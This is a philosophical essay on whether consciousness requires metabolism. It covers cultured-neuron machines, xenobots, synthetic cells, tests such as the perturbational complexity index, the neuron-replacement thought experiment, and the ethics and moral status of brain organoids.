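A brain in a vat would need fluid to float in, a blood supply, a pump, and some way to add oxygen and glucose and remove waste. How much it needed, and where, would change from moment to moment with its activity. In a body, active neurons release glutamate, which leads supporting cells to take up more glucose from the blood. The brain also triggers the release of cortisol and adrenaline, which raise blood glucose. The vat would have to respond to the brain in similar ways, so the brain and its life support would regulate each other. Cosmelli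 and Thompson conclude that a working vat would be a substitute body under the brain's control. In a later paper, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), they argue that the minimal biological requirements for consciousness include a living body.

The body could be necessary for consciousness only because it keeps the brain running, just as a lamp needs a power station even though the light comes from the lamp. The philosopher Ned Block makes an objection of this kind, distinguishing what contributes causally to consciousness from what constitutes it. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody has a clear way to draw this line in a system as interconnected as the brain, so we can't just assume that the body's contribution is only causal. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the body partly constitutes consciousness. They present their own conclusion as a default assumption.

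A system could also respond to the brain without being alive. For example, a pump with excellent sensors could speed up whenever neurons became active but be unable to repair itself. Cosmelli and Thompson think a system this responsive would most likely have to maintain itself too, but that is a prediction about engineering. Their argument is also about a whole brain, and it applies less clearly to DishBrain or the CL1, because a thin layer of neurons survives for months in liquid whose composition barely responds to what the neurons do.

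The *continuity answer* is stricter than the parts answer but less strict than the whole-system answer. It requires the process that controls the system to help maintain the material that carries it out. On this view, a robot's wheels could be plastic, but its controller would have to help maintain itself. The answer draws on Seth's claim that a brain has no sharp boundary between its material and its activity.

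Part of this should be testable. In a properly working computer, the program's state is enough to predict what it will do next, and information about individual electrons adds nothing. Seth describes recent methods for measuring how separate the levels of a complex system are in this sense. Researchers could predict a culture's firing from its earlier firing, then add information about the cells' energy levels and see whether the predictions improved. If they did, the culture's signalling would be hard to separate from its metabolism.

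A positive result wouldn't be enough, though. A laptop slows down when it overheats, so its temperature also helps predict how fast it will compute, and slowing down protects the chip. But nothing the laptop computes builds or repairs the chip. The continuity answer therefore needs evidence both that the cells' condition affects their signalling and that the signalling helps maintain the cells.

Godfrey-Smith (2025, *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*) welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks Seth is probably wrong to extend predictive processing so far beyond perception. If Godfrey-Smith is right, prediction can't be what connects a cell's upkeep to experience, and the continuity answer needs another explanation of why the connection matters. His criticism would not undermine the evidence about neurons that protect themselves by firing, but that evidence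 concerns single cells and shows little about a whole network.

### Does it matter who made the cells?

Seth's reservation about engineered tissue is that people have only modified its cells and have never made a cell. That is no reason to doubt that the cells produce themselves, though someone might still suspect that a mind needs the right kind of origin.

Suppose chemists assembled molecules into a frog cell identical to one from an embryo. Both cells would use up their yolk, repair their membranes and divide in the same way. If only one of them could contribute to a mind, the difference would have no effect on anything either cell did. Real cases also count against the suspicion that an artificial origin matters. Children conceived in a laboratory dish are as conscious as anyone else, and biologists have replaced a bacterium's entire genome with a synthetic one without stopping it from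 growing and dividing.

A system's origin might matter more for which goals are its own. Seth points out that an organism's goals typically come from within, while an ordinary AI agent gets its goals from outside. Evolution helps explain this, since animals that avoided harm left more descendants. A cultured neuron inherits its ways of staying alive from those animals, but engineers gave it the task of hitting the ball in Pong, which is a good reason to doubt that it wants to win. But this is no reason to think that a designed system could never have goals of its own, since dogs' hunger is their own even though people have bred them for thousands of years.

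*Diverse Intelligence*, a reply to Seth, goes further and argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, among other things, make it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. Hybrids make it hard to say exactly where a limit lies, but a continuous range of them is compatible with a real difference between living and nonliving systems. Fresh water and seawater, for example, mix in every proportion, but many fish that live in one die in the other.

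### Cells made from scratch

A research programme led by the philosopher Luisa Damiano and the chemist Pasquale Stano could eventually remove Seth's reservation. In *A Wetware Embodied AI?* (2021), they argue that robots copy an animal's movements and anatomy but leave out the chemical organisation by which its body produces itself. Earlier researchers had tried to capture this organisation in hardware or software. Damiano and Stano propose to build it out of chemicals, using methods for making synthetic cells, which are tiny compartments that perform some of a living cell's functions. This was a long-term goal, because they describe the synthetic cells of the time as non-autopoietic, meaning that they did not produce themselves.

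*Wetware network-based AI*, which they wrote with two colleagues, uses a much simpler system as its minimal example. Pier Luigi Luisi and Varela proposed it in 1989, and a laboratory made it work a year later. It consists of water droplets about five nanometres across in an oily liquid, each with a coat of soap-like molecules:

1. The water in the droplets contains lithium hydroxide. The chemists add an ingredient that sticks to the droplets' coats.
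2. The lithium hydroxide splits this ingredient into two products, and both help to form the coat.
3. The coat grows, but the amount of water stays the same. The droplet becomes unstable and splits.
4. The new droplets pick up more of the ingredient, and the cycle repeats until the ingredient or the lithium hydroxide runs out.

The droplets make material for their own boundary, which a robot's frame does not do. But they don't produce the lithium hydroxide they depend on, so they resemble a xenobot living on its yolk. *Wetware network-based AI* distinguishes a response, which is a temporary change directly triggered by an outside event, from an adaptation, in which the system reorganises its own reactions in a way that keeps it going. To test whether the droplets adapt, it suggests disturbing them, for example by adding the lithium hydroxide in pulses, and checking whether they compensate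 and continue to divide. If they did, the paper would count this as a very elementary form of cognition.

Stano (2025) also wants later systems to anticipate events, and in *Steps to Chemically Embodied Cognition* plans to combine active inference with chemical organization theory, which studies sets of chemicals whose reactions replace everything they use up. Enactivists who reject the free energy principle as an account of life would probably object to active inference but might welcome chemical organization theory.

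Building a complete self-producing cell is still too difficult, so *Wetware network-based AI* suggests starting with systems that regulate themselves but don't produce themselves. An "auxiliary network" of other reactions would supply what they need. This is a sensible way to make progress, but the synthetic cell would again depend on life support, as the neurons in a CL1 depend on their pump. The auxiliary network is supposed to contribute little or nothing to the self-regulation the researchers want to study.

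An early synthetic cell of this kind would therefore meet the metabolism requirement less well than a xenobot. It would contain no living cells to satisfy the parts answer. It wouldn't maintain itself as a whole, and its designers would have deliberately separated its control from much of its upkeep. Damiano and Stano's group may not mind, because they think cognition could arise in chemical systems that aren't alive. But a defender of the requirement wouldn't think that building a system from scratch makes up for its inability to maintain itself.

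### Patients, embryos and tapeworms

Every machine in the table depends on people for food or clean liquid, and so do many conscious patients. A person in intensive care may get oxygen from a ventilator, food through a tube and clean blood from a dialysis machine, and still be awake. If nothing that depends on life support could have a mind, connecting a patient to this equipment would end their consciousness.

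A defender of the whole-system answer could reply that the patient's body still does most of its own maintenance. It directs blood to where it is needed, controls blood sugar and heals wounds, none of which the neurons in a CL1 can do for themselves. That is true, but it means the patient and the CL1 differ in degree. Some patients stay awake while a machine does much of the work of their heart and lungs. This suggests that those organs support consciousness without being part of it, and it counts against the view that the whole body must maintain itself.

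The patient also had an independent life before falling ill, which a culture on a chip never had. But embryos show that a living thing can depend on life support from the start. A human embryo gets its oxygen and food from its mother through the placenta. Much of the placenta grows from the embryo's own cells, so the embryo builds part of its life support, whereas the neurons in a CL1 contribute nothing to their pump. Few people think an early embryo is conscious, so this case is evidence only about self-maintenance.

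A tapeworm lives in conditions almost as comfortable as an incubator's. It has no mouth or gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested. But it builds its own body from this food, and it has to hold on to the wall of the host's gut or it may be swept out. An organism can therefore have plenty of food and still have to do something to survive.

These cases suggest that getting food and oxygen from someone else doesn't disqualify a system. A better question is whether the system regulates what it takes in or does anything to keep the supply coming. Existing cultures do little of either, but engineers could change how they are fed.

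### A hypothetical culture that has to earn its food

The following example is hypothetical, and the numbers are invented. A culture has 24 units of energy in reserve and spends one unit an hour. It also makes one attempt at a task each hour, such as hitting a ball, and gains two units if it succeeds. A success therefore leaves it one unit better off, and a failure leaves it one unit worse off. If *p* is its chance of success, its reserve changes on average by this much each hour:

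2*p* − 1

At 40% success, the culture loses 0.2 units an hour, so on average it starves after 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120 hours, or five days. At exactly 50%, its average loss is zero, but a long enough run of bad luck will eventually finish it off. Above 50%, its reserve tends to grow and it may never starve. The chance that it ever does is:

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)²⁴

The chance of eventually starving is 38% for a culture that succeeds 51% of the time, and less than one in 10,000 for one that succeeds 60% of the time. Small improvements around 50% can therefore decide whether a culture lives. In the CL1 navigation experiment, accuracy with the best settings rose from 39% to 53%. If each correct move had counted as a success, a culture that stayed at 39% would starve after about 109 hours, while one that stayed at 53% would have a 94% chance of never starving.

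In the first of three possible ways of feeding the culture, a pump delivers one unit every hour and hitting the ball brings nothing extra, so the reserve stays at 24 even if the culture misses every ball. Laboratories feed their cultures roughly this way today. This arrangement satisfies the parts answer because the neurons are alive, but not the whole-system answer, because the culture does nothing to secure its supply. It also gives little support to the continuity answer, since firing may help each neuron protect itself but controlling the paddle doesn't help maintain the culture.

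If the pump instead delivers two units for each success and nothing otherwise, the calculation above applies, and playing well keeps the culture alive. (Whether anyone should starve neurons for playing badly is a separate ethical question.) This change makes no difference to the parts answer, because the material is the same. An enactivist would see some progress, but the culture still can't build or repair its pump, so it doesn't meet the whole-system requirement. It also doesn't meet the continuity requirement, at least in a strict form, because a computer links firing to food. A programmer could reverse the rule so that misses brought food, without changing the tissue.

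That last objection is weaker than it looks, because a pet dog's biscuits also depend on a rule that someone else made. Experimenters could learn more by reversing the culture's rule and checking whether it learned to miss. They could also check whether it played differently when its reserve was low, because a system can have something to lose without registering the danger. Suppose the culture succeeded 60% of the time with 12 units or fewer in reserve, and 40% of the time with more. It would last about 3,860 hours on average, or more than five months, compared with five days if it always succeeded 40% of the time. That pattern would be good evidence of adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, even with an artificial pump.

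Tissue that regulated its own uptake would not need a score. The liquid around it would always contain sugar, and the tissue's own chemistry would take in more when it fired more, as happens in a healthy brain. This satisfies the continuity answer best, because the same activity that moved the paddle would also draw in the fuel its cells need to keep working. It also satisfies the parts answer. But a follower of Cosmelli and Thompson would still want the tissue to regulate the rest of its internal conditions and to deal with an outside world. Someone else would still supply the sugar, and the culture could lose every game without getting less of it.

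Real cultures may already do a little of this. Many contain supporting cells of the kind that take up glucose in response to glutamate, although in a brain these cells get it from blood vessels, which a flat culture lacks. Researchers could measure how much glucose a culture absorbs while playing and at rest, then block the response to glutamate and see whether the neurons' firing and health suffer.

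## What these systems can and cannot prove about consciousness

A culture that drew in its own glucose, pumped its own nutrients and steered a robot would meet the metabolism requirement better than DishBrain or the CL1 does. It still wouldn't show whether the requirement is true, because that depends on whether a system that fails the requirement could be conscious.

### What each discovery would mean

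An unconscious CL1 wouldn't refute biological naturalism, which allows for living things that feel nothing. A conscious CL1 wouldn't refute it either, because the CL1 contains living neurons. Only a conscious system that isn't alive would refute it.

| Discovery | Life is necessary | Life is sufficient | The right computation is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious living machine | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
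| An unconscious living machine | Consistent | Refuted | Consistent, unless it runs the right computation |
| A conscious nonliving machine | Refuted | Consistent | Consistent |
| An unconscious nonliving machine | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent, unless it runs the right computation |

A machine that ran the right computation but had no experience could refute computational functionalism. But functionalists don't agree on which computation is the right one, so they could always say that an unconscious organoid was running the wrong one.

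Biopsychism, the claim that life is sufficient for consciousness, is easier to refute, because a single living thing without experience would disprove it. A person in dreamless sleep already looks like a counterexample. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a view close to biopsychism by distinguishing "experience" in the usual sense, how things feel, from "experience" as undergoing the process of staying alive. That process continues in dreamless sleep, and they count anything that undergoes it as conscious. Their view seems to imply that a frog cell in a xenobot is conscious. No experiment on xenobots could count against this, because the cell qualifies by keeping itself alive, whether or not it feels anything.

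A discovery can also favour one view without refuting the other, if the first view makes it more probable. To use invented numbers, suppose a biological naturalist and a functionalist both think there is a 10% chance that a certain organoid is conscious. Learning that it is conscious would favour neither view. Now suppose the biological naturalist gives a xenobot a 1% chance of being conscious, and the functionalist, who doubts that skin cells compute anything relevant, gives it 0.1%. Someone who initially gave each view a 50% chance should become about 91% confident in biological naturalism on learning that the xenobot is conscious. Learning that it is unconscious would lower their confidence only to 49.8%.

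A conscious xenobot would therefore be much stronger evidence than a conscious organoid. It is also much less likely, and Seth writes that xenobot experiments have no direct connection to consciousness yet.

### Neurons bring their metabolism with them

Seth points out that every known conscious system is alive, and concludes that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism. But every uncontroversial example of a conscious system also has neurons, a body and a long evolutionary history. If life always occurs together with these other features, the examples can't show which of them matters for consciousness.

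Cultured neurons pose the same problem because they both metabolize and form networks that process signals. If researchers somehow established that DishBrain was conscious, a biological naturalist could attribute its consciousness to the metabolism, while a functionalist could attribute it to the network.

Xenobots partly separate metabolism from neurons, because they are alive and have no neurons. The neurobot experiments come closer to a controlled comparison, since neurobots and plain swimmers differ mainly in whether they have neurons. Both live on yolk in much the same way, so the comparison would be better for testing whether neurons matter than whether metabolism does.

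An organoid has neurons but no body, and all its cells metabolize, so it could show whether consciousness needs a body but not whether consciousness needs metabolism.

Testing the metabolism requirement would require a system organised like a brain but without a metabolism. The best candidates are electronic, such as neuromorphic chips that communicate in spikes, as neurons do. The most informative comparison would therefore be between a neural culture and a chip that closely copied it. Comparing two kinds of living tissue can't replace this, because both metabolise.

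### Holding the firing fixed

A less ambitious experiment could keep the same tissue but vary whether it controls its own food supply. Suppose a culture's firing controls its nutrient pump for a week, and a computer records how much liquid the pump delivers each minute. The next week, the computer replays that recording, so the culture gets the same food at the same times but no longer controls the pump. The stimulation from the electrodes is the same in both weeks. Half the cultures would go through the two weeks in the opposite order, because cultures change with age.

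The experiment bears on the view that anything with a mind must also keep itself going as a whole, because the culture does more to maintain itself in one week than in the other, with the same neurons and the same food. The experiment has no bearing on the view that living cells are enough, because the cells are alive in both weeks.

The culture's firing would probably differ somewhat between the weeks, so researchers would have to compare periods of similar firing. They could also force the neurons to repeat the earlier week's spikes, but then the electrodes would be causing the firing, and the network might not respond to a new signal as it did before.

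Even if all this worked, it's not clear what the researchers would measure. Every practical sign of consciousness in a culture is a pattern of firing or something that firing causes. If the firing were the same in both weeks, including how it responded to disturbances, any test based on it would give the same result. A defender of the whole-system answer could still say that the culture was conscious in only one of the weeks, and nothing the researchers recorded would settle it. If the firing differed, they would learn that self-maintenance affects neural activity, but not whether consciousness requires it.

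### Why there is no test for a dish

The best-known measure of consciousness that doesn't depend on behaviour is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013. It works roughly as follows:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced it.
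3. The computer makes a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 where the response is clearly above the background activity and a 0 everywhere else.
4. A compression algorithm, much like one that shrinks computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the grid.

The score is then:

PCI = *C* × log₂(*L*) ÷ (*L* × *H*)

*C* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the grid, and *H* is a correction for the proportion of 1s. The score is low if the pulse affects only a small area or sets off the same wave everywhere. It is high if many areas respond in different ways. In the original study, awake people scored higher than people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia.

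In 2016, Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues chose a cutoff by using data from 150 people, including healthy volunteers and patients with brain injuries who could communicate. Their cutoff, 0.31, separated all the cases in which people were conscious, or later reported having been, from the cases in which they reported no experience. The team then tested patients who couldn't communicate. Of 38 with minimal signs of consciousness, 36 scored above the cutoff. So did 9 of 43 who seemed to be in a vegetative state, and some of them may have been conscious without being able to show it.

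This is good evidence that the index works in people. But the researchers could calibrate it only because people can report whether they were conscious. A cell culture can't do this, so there is no way to find the right cutoff for it.

In 2018, a team including Massimini and Maria Sanchez-Vives adapted the index to slices of animal cortex in a dish, stimulating them with electricity instead of a magnetic coil. Neurons in a slice tend to switch between firing together and falling silent together, much as they do in deep sleep. Drugs that reduced this switching made the slice's response more complex. The result helps explain why PCI falls when people lose consciousness. It isn't evidence that the drugs made the slices conscious, and the human cutoff of 0.31 wouldn't apply to slices because the recordings are so different.

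Researchers have applied other measures to cultures and organoids, with results that are even harder to interpret. In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues trained a program to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves, and found that it could also estimate the age of organoids. This suggests some features of electrical activity develop similarly in both. But the program was trained to estimate age, and it's uncertain when babies become conscious, so the result doesn't show whether organoids are conscious.

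Forough Habibollahi, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported in 2023 that DishBrain's cultures came closer to *criticality* when they received signals about the game. Criticality is a balance in which activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads through the whole system. Some researchers associate it with consciousness, but nonliving systems can be critical too, and the team found that criticality alone wasn't enough for the cultures to learn.

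A deeper problem with using PCI to test the metabolism requirement is that the studies that validated it included only living people, so they couldn't show whether a high score means the same thing in something that isn't alive. A detailed computer simulation of a cortex might also score highly. A functionalist could take this as a sign of consciousness, while Seth could reply that simulating a brain doesn't produce experience, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

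In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Christian de Weerd describes Tom McClelland's argument for agnosticism about machine consciousness. Evidence from humans and animals may show which processes go with consciousness in living things, but not why. Without that explanation, McClelland argues, we can't tell whether the same processes would produce consciousness in a machine.

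Jonathan Birch is more optimistic and suggests testing biological theories of consciousness by comparing species, according to de Weerd. If warm blood were necessary for consciousness, for example, only warm-blooded animals should show independent signs of it. One possible sign is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated in time. But this approach can't test whether metabolism is necessary, because every animal has a metabolism.

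Biohybrids could provide some of the missing variation because they differ so much in how far they maintain themselves. One could test for trace conditioning in a culture that controls its food supply and in another that doesn't. But both cultures would consist of cells with a metabolism, and a sign that is reliable in whole animals may not be reliable in a dish. A decoder that stores recent signals could also bridge the time gap between the two events for the neurons.

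### Replacing neurons with chips

David Chalmers has described a thought experiment that does remove the metabolism. It supports the view that living material is unnecessary:

1. A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. The surgeon continues until the whole brain is silicon. The person behaves the same throughout, because each chip does what its neuron did.
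3. If the silicon brain is unconscious, the person's experience must have either vanished at one replacement or faded along the way.
4. If it vanished, a single neuron made the difference between full consciousness and none. If it faded, the person at some point looked carefully at something red, had only a dull experience of it, and sincerely insisted that it was vivid.
5. Both possibilities are hard to believe, so the person probably stays conscious.

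The argument depends on the partly living brains in the middle. It's easy to imagine that an entirely silicon brain feels nothing, but harder to accept that someone with half their neurons left could be so wrong about their own experience.

Seth presents Chalmers's argument as the claim that if replacing one neuron makes no difference, replacing many shouldn't either. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, objects that this is a misreading. Such reasoning fails for a heap of sand, where removing one grain makes no difference but removing them all does, and Chalmers explicitly says his argument doesn't rely on it. His argument relies instead on how strange the mismatch between experience and judgement would be.

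Seth also cites Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion, since someone who thinks the material matters will expect experience to change as the material does. According to the blog, Block no longer holds this view. He seems right to have dropped it, because the argument gives a reason to find such a change in experience implausible, even if a biological naturalist can reject that reason.

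A better objection is that no chip could do everything a neuron does. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes. A chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to protect themselves, and a chip would have to reproduce that firing without having the same need for protection.

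This objection is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion that two systems with exactly the same functional organisation have the same experience, but it challenges the further claim that silicon can have that organisation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about engineering, and cultured neurons could help settle that part. Researchers could silence one neuron in a culture, have a computer predict when it would have fired, and deliver the missing signals to its neighbours. They could then do the same for more neurons and check whether the rest of the culture fired normally and stayed healthy. If it always drifted from normal, however good the computer's predictions were, that would support Cao. Her objection would be weaker if a computer could replace half the neurons without any noticeable effect. Neither result would show whether the culture had any experiences.

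Existing biohybrids aren't intermediate steps of the kind Chalmers describes. The chip in a CL1, for example, doesn't take over the job of a missing neuron. De Weerd mentions a brain organoid connected to a large language model, which would combine living neurons with sophisticated computation, but in a very different way from an animal. A report of pain from such a system would be very weak evidence that it felt pain, because the language model could have produced the same words without the organoid.

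The thought experiment is a bigger problem for the parts answer than for the whole-system answer. Someone who thinks that the brain's own cells must be alive has to say what happens to consciousness as chips replace them. An enactivist could point out that the person with a silicon brain still has a body that eats, breathes and heals, and that the brain still controls it. The body couldn't repair the chips, but it can't repair a pacemaker either. An enactivist could therefore accept that this person is conscious and still deny that the same chips would be conscious without a living body.

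### Is the important property unique to life?

Kleiner thinks engineers could soon build most of the properties Seth discusses into machines that aren't alive. Some AI developers already use predictive processing, and some analogue chips rely on continuous changes and fine timing, as brains do. Geoffrey Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. Biological naturalists who base consciousness on one of these properties may therefore have to accept that a nonliving machine is conscious. If they instead keep switching to whatever properties machines still lack, their theory depends only on what engineers haven't built yet.

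Meditations on Digital Minds reports that Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a robot could be self-producing and that desktop computers arguably already are, but this depends on a loose definition of self-production. A computer may restore its own files, but it doesn't make its casing and circuits from molecules it takes in, as Boden's strongest sense of metabolism requires. A machine that did might well count as alive, which Seth would accept. Kleiner's objection is therefore stronger against predictive processing than against the metabolism requirement.

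But a property that only living things have could still be irrelevant to consciousness. Matthias Michel, another commentator on Seth, points out that people go on breathing under general anaesthesia and fight infections without being aware of it. A biological naturalist can answer that a condition can be necessary for consciousness and still be present in unconscious states. This reply answers the objection but gives no reason to believe that consciousness requires metabolism.

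Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. On this definition, nobody could make a conscious machine by writing down the right design and building it. But an organoid largely organises itself, so scientists can grow one without a full description of it. Kleiner's definition therefore seems to allow for a conscious organoid.

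Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes roles from the things that fill them. For example, fat and batteries can both fill the role of storing energy. A computer might be conscious if consciousness depends on roles, but it might lack something essential if consciousness depends on the particular biological processes that fill those roles in animals. Block tentatively suggests electrochemical signalling, the combination of electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems, as one such process. DishBrain's neurons already signal this way whether or not they control their food supply, so a conscious DishBrain would fit Block's suggestion as well as it fits the metabolism requirement.

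Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between functionalism and the view that only the material matters. They think consciousness involves a kind of computation that conventional digital computers don't perform. A brain combines continuous changes with separate events such as spikes, and its large-scale activity can't be separated from what happens inside its cells. De Weerd explains that they use these features to account for the unity of experience, as when a person sees a dog and hears it bark as parts of one scene. If all experience must be unified, and only this kind of computation can unify it, then conventional computers can't be conscious.

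Cultures and organoids probably compute in roughly this way, since they consist of the same kinds of cells as a brain. The test of whether cells' energy levels help to predict a culture's firing would also provide evidence about this. De Weerd objects that some experiences might not be unified. If so, Milinkovic and Aru may have explained why human experience is unified without showing that a digital computer has no experience.

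Seth argues that biological naturalism will become more convincing if facts about living bodies help explain, predict and control particular features of experience, such as the way emotions feel good or bad. Biohybrids can contribute only indirectly. They can show how a neuron's upkeep affects its firing, but researchers still have to connect that firing to experience in people, who can describe what they feel.

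## Ethical questions raised by living machines

If the metabolism requirement is true, engineers who want to build a machine with a mind have to build one whose survival is at stake, and such a machine can be harmed. If a culture of neurons had to act to get its food, for example, it would be closer to meeting the requirement and to having interests of its own. The closer engineers come to building a machine with a mind, the stronger their obligations to it may be.

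How much more moral concern a culture deserves if it could starve depends on one's theory of mind. For an enactivist, things can go well or badly for the culture to the extent that it keeps itself going. Seth could say that it may still feel nothing, but he would have one less reason to be sure. A computational functionalist will care about whether the culture is fed only if that changes what it computes. So people who say that chatbots can't suffer because they have nothing at stake should worry more than most about a culture that could starve.

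Researchers already make animals work for food. They often restrict a rat's diet until it drops to about 85% of its normal weight, so that it will press a lever for pellets, and they have to stop if its health declines. A similar limit for cultures would be easy to design. The pump could always deliver enough to keep the cells healthy, and more when the culture played well. However, a culture that can't starve has little at stake, which weakens the experiment. A better compromise might be to let the culture's reserve fall to a limit chosen in advance and then feed it whatever its score. The researchers could still see whether it played differently as its food ran low.

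Laboratories also throw cultures away. The neurons in a CL1 last up to six months, and FinalSpark used over 1,000 organoids in three years. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates at a 2025 meeting asked how we should think about creating and destroying neural tissue just for computing.

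If death is bad because it takes away future enjoyment, discarding a culture that cannot enjoy anything does not harm it. If the culture could suffer but not enjoy anything, keeping it running would be worse than discarding it. An enactivist could object that disposal ends a self-maintaining process, but so does washing yeast out of a bread bowl. The culture's treatment during its months of use therefore seems more important than its disposal. For anyone still worried about disposal, giving an anaesthetic first would be an inexpensive precaution.

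### Four grounds for moral status

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, not only because somebody owns it or is fond of it. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this status. The table applies four common answers to a xenobot, a brain organoid, and a strip of cultured muscle that moves a robot.

| Ground | Xenobot | Muscle strip | Brain organoid |
|---|---|---|---|
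| Sentience | Very unlikely, since it has no neurons | Very unlikely | Unlikely today, less clear for future organoids |
| A good of its own | Weak. It heals but can't feed itself. | Its cells at most | Partial. It grows and organises itself but can't secure its supplies. |
| Human origin | No, though an anthrobot has it | Only if the cells are human | Yes, if the cells are human |
| Relations to people | Only if people come to care about it | Perhaps, as part of someone's artificial arm | Strong for some donors |

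Sentience is the least controversial ground for moral concern, because almost everyone agrees that pain matters. But there is no validated test for sentience in tissue grown in a dish. Participants at the Asilomar Conference noted that the largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee, and that scientists increasingly regard bees as possibly sentient. But a bee's neurons control a body, so a similar neuron count is only weak evidence that an organoid is sentient.

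The participants had better reasons for doubting that today's organoids are sentient. Organoids lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many scientists think consciousness needs in mammals. Unless researchers transplant them, they also lack senses, a way to act, and any regulation of an internal environment. Such regulation is close to the metabolism requirement. An engineer who wired an organoid to a camera, a wheel and its own nutrient pump would provide substitutes for three of these four missing things. Much of the case against sentience therefore applies only to organoids that haven't been built into robots.

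Others think that a living thing can have a good of its own without feeling anything. A tree, for example, is worse off in a drought. The philosopher Paul Taylor called organisms "teleological centres of life" for this reason and thought they all deserve moral consideration. Simon Coghlan and Kobi Leins pointed out in *Living robots* (2020) that this view is hard to apply to xenobots, which lack the integrated self-maintenance of an organism. They suggested that xenobots are arguably "life-forms" but not organisms.

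Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, apply Jonas's ethics and reach a more generous conclusion. On their reading, a biohybrid robot would have intrinsic value because it is alive, and we would have a duty to protect it. This is hard to accept without some limit, since every cell in a muscle strip is alive, and so are the bacteria we kill with mouthwash. Enactivism doesn't supply that limit, because it explains how a bacterium can have something at stake, but a further premise is needed to conclude that anyone should care.

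The human origin of a living machine's cells is a weaker reason to protect the machine than it sounds. Cultured skin is also human, but that does not give it moral status. If a mouse organoid and a human organoid could feel the same pain, hurting either would be equally bad. The origin of the cells matters mainly because it creates duties to the donor.

A machine's relationships with people may also create duties toward it. Mestre and colleagues imagine household robots with living muscle that never speak but become companions, and whose owners start to wonder whether the robots feel pain. A virtue ethicist, who judges actions by the character they express and develop, would advise treating the robots kindly whether or not they do. This is sensible, but it applies equally to a plastic robot with a friendly face. It also doesn't cover an organoid in an incubator that nobody has grown fond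 of.

Of the four, sentience gives the clearest reason to protect the tissue itself. Nobody can test for it, so the practical question is how careful to be.

### Birch's precautionary framework

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence both leaves a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore and is detailed enough to show what might harm the system and what precautions might help. He calls a system that falls short an *investigation priority* if further research could plausibly change that.

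Anyone whose decisions could make a sentience candidate suffer has to consider precautions, and any precautions must be proportionate to the risk. Birch would ask panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to judge what is proportionate, because the judgement involves values as well as facts.

Birch is sceptical about the sentience of current organoids because of how they are organised, not because they are small. He proposes that an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. A moratorium or ban on that type of organoid might then be proportionate. The brainstem also controls breathing and heart rate, so an enactivist might object that a brainstem in a dish would lack the lungs and heart it is equipped to regulate.

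This approach has already influenced the law. In 2021, Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence on crabs, octopuses and their relatives for the British government, and the review contributed to the animals' inclusion in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. It used eight criteria, some anatomical and others behavioural, such as whether an animal weighs the risk of injury against something it wants. A culture that played more boldly when its food was low would come close to meeting that behavioural criterion, although researchers would first have to rule out that the decoder had caused the change in play.

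The main objection is that somebody has to decide which theories of consciousness are realistic. *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, describes an assembloid that joins sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical organoids. Researchers use it to study how touch and pain signals reach the cortex. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the thalamus and cortex might already worry about it, though it has no brainstem to regulate waking and sleep.

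Birch can reply that a brainstem is sufficient but not necessary for an organoid to be a sentience candidate. That works, but each additional theory used to identify candidates brings more medical research under restriction, so it helps if the first consequence of candidacy is mild. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics borrows Birch's term and suggests extra mandatory ethical review for possible candidates. The review would consider how complex the tissue is, whether it interacts with a computer or an animal, and whether the researchers aim, for example, to reproduce responses to pain.

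### Limits based on development

The ethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu propose more concrete rules in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (2020). They would treat a brain organoid that can't be conscious like any other human tissue. If it might be conscious, researchers would have to follow rules like those for animal experiments. The expected benefits would have to justify the possible harm, and if a less worrying method were available, researchers would have to use it instead. They could use only as many organoids as the experiment needs, and make them only as sophisticated as it requires. Organoids that might develop more advanced mental abilities would need still stronger protection.

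Koplin and Savulescu suggest treating an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembles a fetal brain at about 20 weeks of gestation. Laboratories could apply this rule now, and it would not restrict most current research.

But an organoid doesn't have a single age. Most resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, while a few kept for years have some characteristics of a newborn's brain. Even those lack blood vessels and a body. The flat layer of neurons in a CL1 doesn't match any stage of fetal development. A rule based on age could therefore restrict the use of an old organoid that does very little and overlook a young culture that has learned to perform a task to get nutrients.

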